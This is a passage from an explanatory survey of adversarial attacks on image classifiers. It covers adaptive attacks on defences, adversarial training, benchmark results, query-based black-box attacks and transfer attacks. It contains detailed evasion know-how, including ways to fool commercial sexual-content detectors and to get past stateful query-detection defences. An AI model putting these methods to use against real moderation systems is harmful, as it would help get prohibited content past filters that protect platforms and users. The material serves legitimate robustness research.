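Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often tested a new defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. Tramèr's team needed no new techniques for their own attacks, which were simpler than those in the original papers and usually consisted of gradient descent with a better-chosen loss.

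One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the k largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture could alter which outputs were kept, so the final answer changed abruptly and the gradient was useless. Although Tramèr and colleagues had the model, they found that black-box methods worked better for some losses that are hard to differentiate. Against defences that try to detect adversarial examples, they often took an ordinary picture from another class and altered the attacked picture until the network's internal activations matched those of the ordinary one.

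Adding adversarial training didn't reliably fix these defences. Many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the defence also weakened the attack that produced the training examples. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. An unusual new defence that scores well on AutoAttack therefore still needs to be tested with attacks designed for it.

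### Signs that a test has gone wrong

Some test results are a sign that the attack is at fault, because they contradict the rules of the test. Carlini and colleagues include these in their checklist:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker could run the same black-box attack and has the gradients as well |
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The many-step attack has probably become stuck |
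| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | Every change within the smaller budget is also within the larger one |
| Some pictures survive an unlimited budget | The attacker could simply swap in a picture of another class |
| Random search succeeds where gradients fail | The gradient should lead to such examples more easily |
| Doubling the steps raises the success rate | The attack stopped too early |

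A few claims of robustness can't be true of any defence. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. That is enough to turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no model can do better than guessing.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing white-box and black-box attacks picture by picture, since a white-box attack can do better on average and still miss examples that a black-box attack finds. They also warn against treating their checklist as proof that a defence works, because a useless defence could pass every check and some of the strongest defences don't meet every recommendation. Defences that use randomness, for instance, can defeat the usual gradient-free attacks, so a black-box attack's poor result doesn't rule out gradient masking. In 2019, they counted about one paper that independently re-tested published defences for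 every ten that proposed new ones.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Madry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as the problem of making the average loss small after an attacker has made it as large as possible on each picture:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The attacker tries to find the inner maximum, while the defender adjusts the network's parameters to find the outer minimum. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD. For each small batch of pictures, the training program runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with the usual ten PGD steps, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as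 in ordinary training.

Goodfellow and colleagues had used a version of adversarial training that needed less computation in 2014, giving equal weight to the loss on ordinary examples and the loss on FGSM examples. It cut their maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, as would be expected if the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

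But a network can resist FGSM and still have adversarial examples, because it can learn to distort its gradients close to the training pictures, which defeats a one-step attack. PGD makes this shortcut much harder but doesn't rule it out. TRADES, a popular version of adversarial training, balances accuracy on ordinary pictures against robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites later work showing that TRADES can mask gradients under certain settings.

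Some other defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. A leading example, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and picks the most common answer. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the guaranteed sizes are typically too small to cover every change that people can't see, and that the method takes a lot of computation.

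### The best results so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed RobustBench in July 2026, when the top models for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet used MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network after training. The leaderboard is an incomplete record of the field. It had no entries newer than 2024, and its top ImageNet score was well below a result that *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had reported with the same budget and AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reported robust accuracy close to the leaderboard's best and higher accuracy on unaltered pictures.

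| Model | Test set | L∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, top of RobustBench | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| Vision transformer by Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74.97% | 95.76% |
| MeanSparse, top of RobustBench | ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |
| Vision transformer by Wang and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | 71.0% | 83.9% |

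The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

Making a model robust still lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared defended models with published results for undefended models of the same architecture, and the defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These comparisons aren't perfectly controlled, because the undefended figures come from different papers and training recipes.

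Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed since Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy in 2024. They trained their model on 300 million synthetic pictures, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. From the trend across many smaller models, they predicted that robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off near 90%, which is about how well they estimated humans do on the same attacked pictures. Reaching that level with existing methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, but it suggests that better methods matter more than larger training runs.

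Wang and colleagues had more success with scale on ImageNet. They trained a billion-parameter model on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web, and saved computation by using small pictures and weak attacks for most of the training. They beat the previous best robust accuracy of 59.6%, using about 15 times as much computation, and saw no sign that the gains from scale were levelling off.

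These figures all describe robustness to one kind of change. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training against L∞ changes gave only limited protection under other norms. Scale seems to help here as well. Wang and colleagues trained their model only against L∞ changes, but it kept 70.4% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 2. But according to *Auto-ART*, a broader test called MultiRobustBench covered 16 models and nine types of attack at 20 strengths, and worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

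## How does an attacker who can only query the model find them?

A black-box attacker who can send pictures to the model has to learn from its answers. If the answers include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from them, or try random changes and keep those that lower the correct class's score. If the answers are only labels, the attacker can start from a picture that the model already gets wrong and move it gradually closer to the original. (Attackers can also use the answers to train a surrogate model for a transfer attack.)

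### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker can measure the slope of the loss for one colour value by raising it slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the two results. If L is a loss computed from the returned scores, and eᵢ is a change to value i alone, the estimate is

ĝᵢ = [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where h is a small number, such as 0.0001 on the 0-to-1 scale. Suppose the loss is 2.30012 when a value rises from 0.5 to 0.5001, and 2.29998 when it falls to 0.4999. The slope is then 0.00014/0.0002, or 0.7.

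An attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences, which takes two queries per input value. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so estimating one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and a PGD attack of 100 steps would take about 30 million.

The attack in *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) minimises nearly the same expression as the Carlini and Wagner attack, but uses the logarithms of the returned probabilities instead of the logits, which the attacker can't see. To avoid computing the full gradient, it picks 128 values at random at each step, estimates their slopes with 256 queries and adjusts them immediately. For large pictures, it searches for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to full size, which leaves only 3,072 values to adjust.

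On CIFAR-10, untargeted ZOO fooled the network on every picture, with changes only slightly larger than the white-box attack's (an average L2 size of 0.20, against 0.18). On ImageNet, it fooled Inception-v3, which takes larger inputs of 299 × 299 pixels, on 88.9% of pictures, while the white-box attack succeeded on all of them. ZOO's changes were also about three times as large. It used at most 384,000 queries per picture, fewer than it would need to estimate one full gradient at that input size.

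Targeted attacks needed many more queries. In one deliberately hard case, ZOO took about 3.9 million queries to find the first altered image of a bagel that Inception-v3 labeled as a grand piano.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once. Their attack is known as NES, after natural evolution strategies, the optimisation method it uses. It adds a faint pattern of random noise to the picture, subtracts the same pattern from another copy, and compares the scores. With n noise patterns u₁ to uₙ, the estimate is

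ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ,

where P is the model's probability for the class the attacker wants and σ sets the strength of the noise. Each bracket measures how much the probability rises along one pattern. Patterns that help count positively, patterns that hurt count negatively, and the average approaches the true gradient as n grows. The attacker then uses the estimate in ordinary PGD.

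With 25 patterns, a step takes 50 queries instead of 301,056. The estimate is very rough, since 25 measurements can't determine 150,528 slopes, and most of each step is effectively random. But the random part largely cancels out, as in the FGSM example, while the small useful part of each step adds up.

Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. They also reported that Clarifai's commercial detector for sexual content charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. The last column applies that price to their query counts.

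| The attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at Clarifai's 2018 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| The top score only | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| The label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

The label-only version needs so many queries because it has to estimate a score that another attack would get from one query. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture, queries the model with each, and counts how many still get the wanted label. If 70 of 100 copies do, the picture is further inside the wanted class than if only 55 do.

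Ilyas and colleagues also used the top-score method to carry out the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only a few of its several thousand classes.

### Random search with squares

Estimating a gradient turned out to be unnecessary. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced the random search that later became part of AutoAttack. Their measure of progress is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so the attack has succeeded once this margin is negative. The L∞ version works like this:

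1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each of the three colours up or down by the full budget ε, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, set the whole square to either ε above or ε below the original picture, again at random.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the margin has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with gradually smaller squares until the model gives a wrong label or the queries run out.

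For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares start 50 pixels wide and end 3 pixels wide. Each attempt takes one query. Every value is always changed by the maximum the budget allows, except where that would make it darker than black or brighter than white.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on three ImageNet networks with a budget of 0.05. It failed on 0.3% of pictures for Inception-v3 and on none for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Successful attacks averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, compared with 471, 129 and 95 for SignHunter, the closest competitor. The median for VGG-16 was one query, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half the pictures. These attacks were untargeted, so the counts aren't comparable with the NES figures above.

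The shape of the changes strongly affects how many queries an attack needs. On ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, took an average of 401 queries. Grouping the same number of pixels into squares cut that to 153, and using one sign per colour across the square cut it to 73. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain this by the small square filters that the first layer of such networks passes over the picture. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers more filter positions than any other shape.

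Square Attack can also expose gradient masking. A network that Madry and colleagues adversarially trained on handwritten digits against L∞ changes also seemed fairly robust to L2 changes. With an L2 budget of 2.5, PGD reduced its accuracy only to 36.0% even after 100 restarts, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

### When the model returns only a label

An attacker who sees only labels can't tell which small changes to a correctly classified picture helped, because most of them leave the label the same. One way round this is to look for the decision boundary, where the label changes. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues studied the problem in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), before attacks on deep networks began. Their classifiers divide all inputs into two regions, one of them convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points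 stays inside it. For these classifiers, an attacker can find a nearly minimal change without mapping the whole boundary, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of input values. The regions of a deep network don't generally have such a simple shape.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack that worked on large image networks without a surrogate. It starts from a picture that already has a wrong label, which can be random noise for an untargeted attack or any picture of the wanted class for a targeted one. At each step, the attack moves the picture in a random direction that keeps it at the same distance from the original, and checks that the label is still wrong. If so, it moves the picture slightly towards the original and checks again. It discards any move that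 restores the correct label.

The attack adjusts the size of its random moves. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a move, about half the moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the moves are too large and the attack shortens them. In one example, it started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person could see only a cat, but the network still labelled the picture "Dalmatian".

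Given enough queries, Boundary Attack's results were about as good as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, its median squared change was less than half that of the Carlini and Wagner attack and about a third larger than that of DeepFool, another white-box attack. But it needed about 1.2 million queries per picture to achieve this. It also worked on Clarifai's models for recognising brands and celebrities, although most of those pictures needed much larger changes than ImageNet pictures, and some had slightly visible noise.

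Boundary Attack wastes information, because it simply discards the moves that restore the correct label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used those moves too. Suppose the current picture x lies on the boundary. Their attack makes B small random moves of length δ from it, in directions u₁ to u_B, and records φ = +1 if the label is wrong and φ = −1 if it is correct. The average

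(1/B) · Σ_b φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

then points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the region of wrong labels. It approximates the direction of the gradient there, although the attacker has seen no scores.

Each round of HopSkipJump starts with a binary search between the current picture and the original, which takes ten queries to locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between them. The attack then estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, using 100 random moves in the first round and more in later ones. Finally, it steps away from the boundary in that direction, halving the step until the model mislabels the result. The next binary search usually ends closer to the original.

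Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two attacks against a ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the median L2 distance between the original picture and the adversarial one.

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
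| Targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

At this picture size, an L2 distance of 2.30 means that pixel values typically change by about 1.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and a distance of 38.79 means about 25 steps. After 5,000 queries, untargeted HopSkipJump was therefore making nearly invisible changes, while the targeted version's changes were still obvious. White-box targeted attacks reached a distance of 0.96, and targeted HopSkipJump did not come close to that within 25,000 queries.

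Later attacks cut down on the binary search. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without finding the exact boundary along either. It tries both at the same distance from the original, and if only one gives a wrong label, that direction is better. All these query counts are upper limits on what an attacker needs, and new methods have tended to lower them.

### Watching for runs of similar queries

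Limiting the query rate is a weak defence against attacks this efficient. When HopSkipJump came out, Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, enough for 20,000 queries in about 11 minutes. A more distinctive sign of a query attack is a long run of nearly identical pictures.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for runs of similar queries in each account's history, rather than judging each picture separately. Its detector banned accounts whose queries were too similar, but an attacker could get round it by opening more accounts.

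*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with those from all accounts and refuses to answer suspicious ones. Comparing full pictures would be too slow, so it gives each picture a short fingerprint. It rounds the colour values coarsely, which removes very small changes, and then takes every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for ImageNet). It turns each run into a number using a cryptographic hash that includes a secret value, so an attacker can't predict the result. A CIFAR-10 picture produces 3,053 of these numbers, and Blacklight keeps the first 50 in numerical order as the fingerprint. If two fingerprints share more than a set number of these, such as 25, it treats the pictures as part of an attack.

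Li and colleagues tested the detector against five attacks, including NES, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack. It detected most of the attacks after two to six queries, and Boundary Attack after an average of fewer than 40. When it rejected every query it detected, none of the attacks succeeded.

They argued that evasion would be extremely difficult, because an attacker looking for a small change has to send similar pictures. They also argued that harmless queries are rarely so similar, but their evidence came from randomly chosen test pictures. Real users may upload several shots of the same scene or slightly edited copies of one photograph, which would make false alarms more likely.

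Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) overturned the claim about evasion in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. They pointed out that each refusal gives the attacker information about which queries the defence treats as similar. They adapted six known attacks to use that information and tested them on Blacklight and three other defences. The original attacks never succeeded against Blacklight. For every combination of dataset and defence in their main comparison, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. The extra queries would have cost between $1 and $18 at online services' prices.

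Some attacks remained much weaker than others. The adapted Boundary Attack succeeded only 38% of the time against Blacklight on ImageNet. But an attacker can choose the method that works best, so a defence has to stop all of them. Query monitoring also does nothing against transfer attacks.

### The cost of flagged queries

Counting all queries equally makes sense when the attacker pays a fixed fee for each one. It makes less sense for a social network that filters uploads. Ordinary pictures attract no attention, while each upload that the filter flags as prohibited may bring the account closer to suspension. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore proposed a different measure:

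cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged.

Here Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number the classifier flags, c₀ is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. A successful adversarial example isn't flagged, by definition, but many of the attempts leading up to it are.

Debenedetti and colleagues counted both kinds of query for several label-only attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ImageNet has no prohibited content, so they counted a query as flagged if the network still gave the picture its original label. The table includes RayS, a simple search that tries reversing the change in one rectangle at a time.

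| Attack | Median distance reached | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L∞ of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Boundary Attack does far better here than in the earlier comparison, where its median distance was still 31.95 after 5,000 queries. Debenedetti and colleagues used some later optimisations of the attacks, so settings as well as design probably contributed to the original gap between Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump.

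An attack can trigger fewer flags by changing how it searches for the boundary. Suppose the line from a misclassified picture to the original has 1,000 possible stopping points. Binary search needs about ten queries, and the classifier flags about half of them. Starting at the misclassified end and moving one point at a time triggers only one flag, at the boundary, but may need up to 1,000 queries. Taking large steps first and then small ones triggers two flags and needs at most about 63 queries. The paper's title comes from a well-known puzzle with the same structure, which is to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking.

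The method worked well for RayS, which uses most of its queries to measure distances. Across three tasks, the modified attack reached a median distance of 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original, but it made two to three times as many queries in total.

HopSkipJump benefited much less, because it uses most of its queries for random moves around the boundary, and the attacker can't know in advance which of those the classifier will flag. The modified L2 version cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. That would be worthwhile only if a flagged query hurt the attacker roughly 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, which may be realistic if flags lead to account bans.

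Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 ImageNet pictures. The original attack needed 172 flagged queries to reduce the median change to 32/255, and the modified one needed 79. Changes of that size are noticeable, and the detector was much harder to fool than the laboratory models.

They suspect that the picture format was partly responsible. Commercial services expect ordinary 8-bit pictures, in which no colour value can change by less than 1/255, but many published attacks depend on much finer adjustments. ZOO's usual step of 0.0001, for example, is about a fortieth of that minimum. If the attacker lost an account with each flag, even the modified RayS would use up dozens of accounts on a single picture.

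## How often does an example made on one model fool another?

Adversarial examples made on one model fool another anywhere from less than 1% of the time to nearly always, depending on the two models, the attack, and whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. The transfer rate is the share of examples made on one model (the surrogate) that the other (the target) gets wrong.

### Five types of model on handwritten digits

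Szegedy and colleagues had found transfer between neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether it also happens between other types of model. They used MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and five types of classifier:

- a neural network
- logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit
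- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which also uses weighted sums but keeps its boundaries as far as possible from the training examples
- a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single pixels
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image

They first tested transfer between models of the same type. They split the 50,000 training images into five equal parts, trained one model of each type on each part, and attacked each of the 25 models using 10,000 test images. Logistic regression was the most vulnerable, with transfer rates above 94% between any two models. Neural networks had rates of at least 49%, and the other three types were more resistant. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) illustrates why logistic regression is so vulnerable, using two such models trained on different images of 3s and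 7s. The two models learn similar weights, so similar changes fool both.

To test transfer between types of model, Papernot and colleagues trained one model of each of five types on all the training images. The SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The decision tree was the easiest target, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on which model the examples were made on. The neural network was the hardest, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. An ensemble that gave the five models' most common answer offered limited protection, misclassifying 44.14% of the examples made on logistic regression.

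These rates are not a clean ranking of the source models, because the attack on the decision tree changed the images by less than a tenth as much as the other attacks did. Its examples therefore had less chance of fooling other models. The other attacks allowed large changes, such as 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale for the neural network.

Transfer can also work much better in one direction than in the other. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018), examples made on neural networks fooled SVMs much more often than random changes did, while examples made on SVMs fooled neural networks only slightly more often than random changes did. An example's success on one type of target also only weakly predicts its success on another. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) measured how often individual examples fooled many targets of two different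 types, and the correlation between the two success rates was only 0.24.

### Training a surrogate from the target's answers

An attacker without a suitable surrogate can train one by querying the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, developed the method for neural networks, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* extended it to other models. The attacker needs only labels:

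1. Collect a few typical images, such as 100 digits, and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a surrogate on these images and labels.
3. Make a changed copy of each image, using the surrogate's gradient.
4. Ask the target to label the copies, add them to the training set, and train the surrogate again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The copy of an image x is

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ f_ỹ(x)),

where ỹ is the label the target gave to x, f_ỹ is the surrogate's output for that label, and λ is the step size, 0.1 in these experiments. The copies test the directions in which the surrogate's answer changes fastest. If the surrogate has put a boundary in the wrong place, the target's labels help to correct it. The surrogate doesn't need to be especially accurate at recognising digits, but it does need to make the same decisions as the target.

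The training set doubles in each round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. To save queries, Papernot and colleagues switched after three rounds to adding only 400 randomly selected copies per round, which cut the total for ten rounds to 3,600. They also reversed the direction of the step every three rounds, which on its own raised the agreement between a neural-network surrogate and a neural-network target from 78.01% to 89.28%. With both changes, agreement was 82.90%.

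Some targets were harder to copy. With both changes, the neural-network surrogate agreed with a decision tree on only 48.62% of test images. SVMs made poor surrogates for other types of model, matching about 12% of the labels from a neural network or logistic regression, which is close to guessing among ten digits.

Papernot and colleagues then attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google. They uploaded the MNIST training images to each company's machine-learning service, which trained a classifier without revealing its design. Both classifiers were about 92% accurate. The table gives their error rates on 10,000 adversarial examples made with FGSM and a budget of 0.3.

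| Queries used to train the surrogate | Amazon, neural-network surrogate | Amazon, logistic-regression surrogate | Google, neural-network surrogate | Google, logistic-regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both changes | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The error rates include the roughly 8% of images that the classifiers got wrong without any attack. Amazon's classifier was also an easy target. Amazon disclosed that it used logistic regression, the type with the highest transfer rates in the earlier test. Google did not disclose its method. Papernot and colleagues also added the adversarial examples to the training data and had Google's service train a new classifier. Examples made on a new surrogate still fooled this classifier 94.2% of the time after three rounds and 100% after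 six.

After these 800 queries, the attacker can make any number of examples without querying the target again, whereas the attacks in the previous section need new queries for every picture. But a digit classifier is much easier to imitate than one that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) notes that the simple version of this method takes many queries to produce a useful surrogate. An attacker who can download a model already trained on similar photographs can use that as the surrogate without making any queries.

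### From one image network to another

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and an L∞ budget of 16/255, and made most of the examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They tested them on ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The table shows some of the untargeted attacks.

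| Attack | Main technique | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Basic iterative | Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | Momentum and nearby gradients | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% |
| GRA | Nearby gradients | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% |
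| MEF | Search for flat regions | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| DIM | Random resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| BSR | Shuffled and rotated blocks | 99.0% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 54.3% |
| BFA | Feature loss | 98.4% | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% |
| OPS | Many transformations and random changes | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

The basic iterative attack, which is PGD without the random start, fools ResNet-50 almost every time, but its examples transfer to other models less well than those made with FGSM. FGSM fools ResNet-50 only about half the time, and it fools VGG-16 slightly more often, even though its gradients come from ResNet-50.

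The usual explanation is overfitting, the same problem that makes a model do well on its training data and badly on new data. Two networks trained on similar pictures respond to many of the same broad patterns, but the fine details of their losses differ. FGSM takes only one step, so it can't follow those details. The basic iterative attack can, so it adapts the picture to details of the surrogate's loss that the target doesn't share. After ten steps, the picture is better adapted to ResNet-50 than to any other model.

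The size of the changes may also affect how often an example fools another model. FGSM moves every colour value by the full 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, unless the value reaches 0 or 255 first. The iterative attack moves each value by 1.6 at a time, so a value reaches the 16-step limit only if all ten moves go in the same direction. Its changes therefore tend to be smaller, although both attacks have the same limit.

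### Momentum and nearby gradients

Momentum makes the iterative attack less sensitive to individual bends in the loss. The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients,

gₖ₊₁ = μ·gₖ + ∇ₓL(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₖ, y)‖₁,

and moves each colour value according to the sign of g. The division puts gradients from different steps on the same scale, and μ sets how much weight the older ones keep. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradients for one colour value are 3, −1, 2 and −2.5. The basic attack moves the value up, down, up and down, and it ends where it started. The running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 1.5, so the momentum attack moves it up all four times.

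*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest in which this method won both attack tracks. Teams submitted 91 untargeted attacks and 107 defences, and the attackers couldn't query the defences. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret pictures with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. The winning untargeted attack applied momentum to eight networks at once and scored 78%, compared with 35% for FGSM, the best of the organisers' baselines. The winner succeeded only 14% of the time against the defence that resisted it best.

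Later attacks also average gradients from several points around the current picture. A direction that raises the loss at all of them is less likely to depend on a small quirk of the surrogate. VMI-FGSM uses nearby gradients to correct the gradient at each step. GRA does this in a similar way and also discourages pixel values from switching direction between steps. MEF searches for a picture where the surrogate's loss is high and stays high under small changes. Such a picture is more likely to fool the target even if the target's loss has a slightly different shape.

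### Transforming the picture

The attacker can also compute gradients on altered versions of the picture. DIM, an early example, randomly resizes the picture and adds a border before each gradient calculation. The attack then has to find changes that work at several sizes and positions, which are less likely to depend on exactly how one network treats individual pixels. Admix mixes in a faint picture from another class, while BSR cuts the picture into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. The attacker applies the resulting changes to the original picture, not to the altered versions.

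OPS combines transformations with random changes to the adversarial example and had the best average result in the benchmark. Its success rate on the vision transformer was 90.6%, compared with 7.5% for the basic iterative attack. It also fooled a defence called HGD on 98.1% of pictures. HGD uses a network to remove adversarial changes before classification and won the defence track of the 2017 contest with a score of 95%.

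These gains can require much more computation. An attack that averages gradients over 20 altered copies does about 20 times as much work per step as one that uses a single copy. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the amount of computation used. They also recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, as a real attacker usually would.

Part of each success rate may not be due to the attack, because the benchmark counts every mislabelled picture as a success. An adversarially trained network mislabelled 39.7% of pictures under the basic iterative attack and 47.6% under the much stronger MEF. These rates are close, so the network would probably have mislabelled many of those pictures without an attack.

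### Attacking the features inside a network

A standard attack is designed to change the surrogate's final answer. Huang, Katsman and colleagues argued in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* that such attacks overfit to the surrogate's architecture and internal features. Their method starts with an adversarial example and increases its effect on one of the surrogate's middle layers. The middle layers of different networks tend to respond to similar things, such as textures and parts of objects, even when the final layers use them differently.

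The choice of features matters a great deal. In the benchmark, this method averaged 37.7% across the 13 models and defences, slightly below the 38.3% for plain MI-FGSM. A later attack, FIA, weights each feature by its importance to the correct answer, estimated by covering random parts of the picture. BFA refines those weights to rely less on features specific to the surrogate, and averaged 71.6%.

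### Using several surrogates

An example that fools several different networks is more likely to fool another one. Goodfellow reproduces an early test by Liu and colleagues, in which the attacker made each example on four of five networks and tried it on the fifth. The fifth network's accuracy fell to between 0% and 6%. However, three of the five were versions of ResNet, so the fifth was often closely related to some of the other four.

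In a harder test, Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on four convolutional networks and tried them on vision transformers. Using all four networks instead of ResNet-50 alone raised the momentum attack's success rate from 14.5% to 32.2% on the standard vision transformer, and from 28.1% to 65.3% on another called Swin. The 32.2% is still below what the best single-surrogate attacks achieved, perhaps because four similar surrogates can share the same weaknesses.

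Attackers can also change the surrogate itself. Some methods alter how gradients pass back through its layers, and others retrain it to give more transferable gradients. One retraining method, DRA, reached a 75.3% success rate on the vision transformer.

### New methods that lose to old ones

Many attacks in the benchmark did worse than methods published before them. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9%, compared with 52.7% for the older VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, which often left out strong earlier attacks. For example, some papers on attacks that transform the picture compared them only with attacks that modify the gradient, which tend to perform worse.

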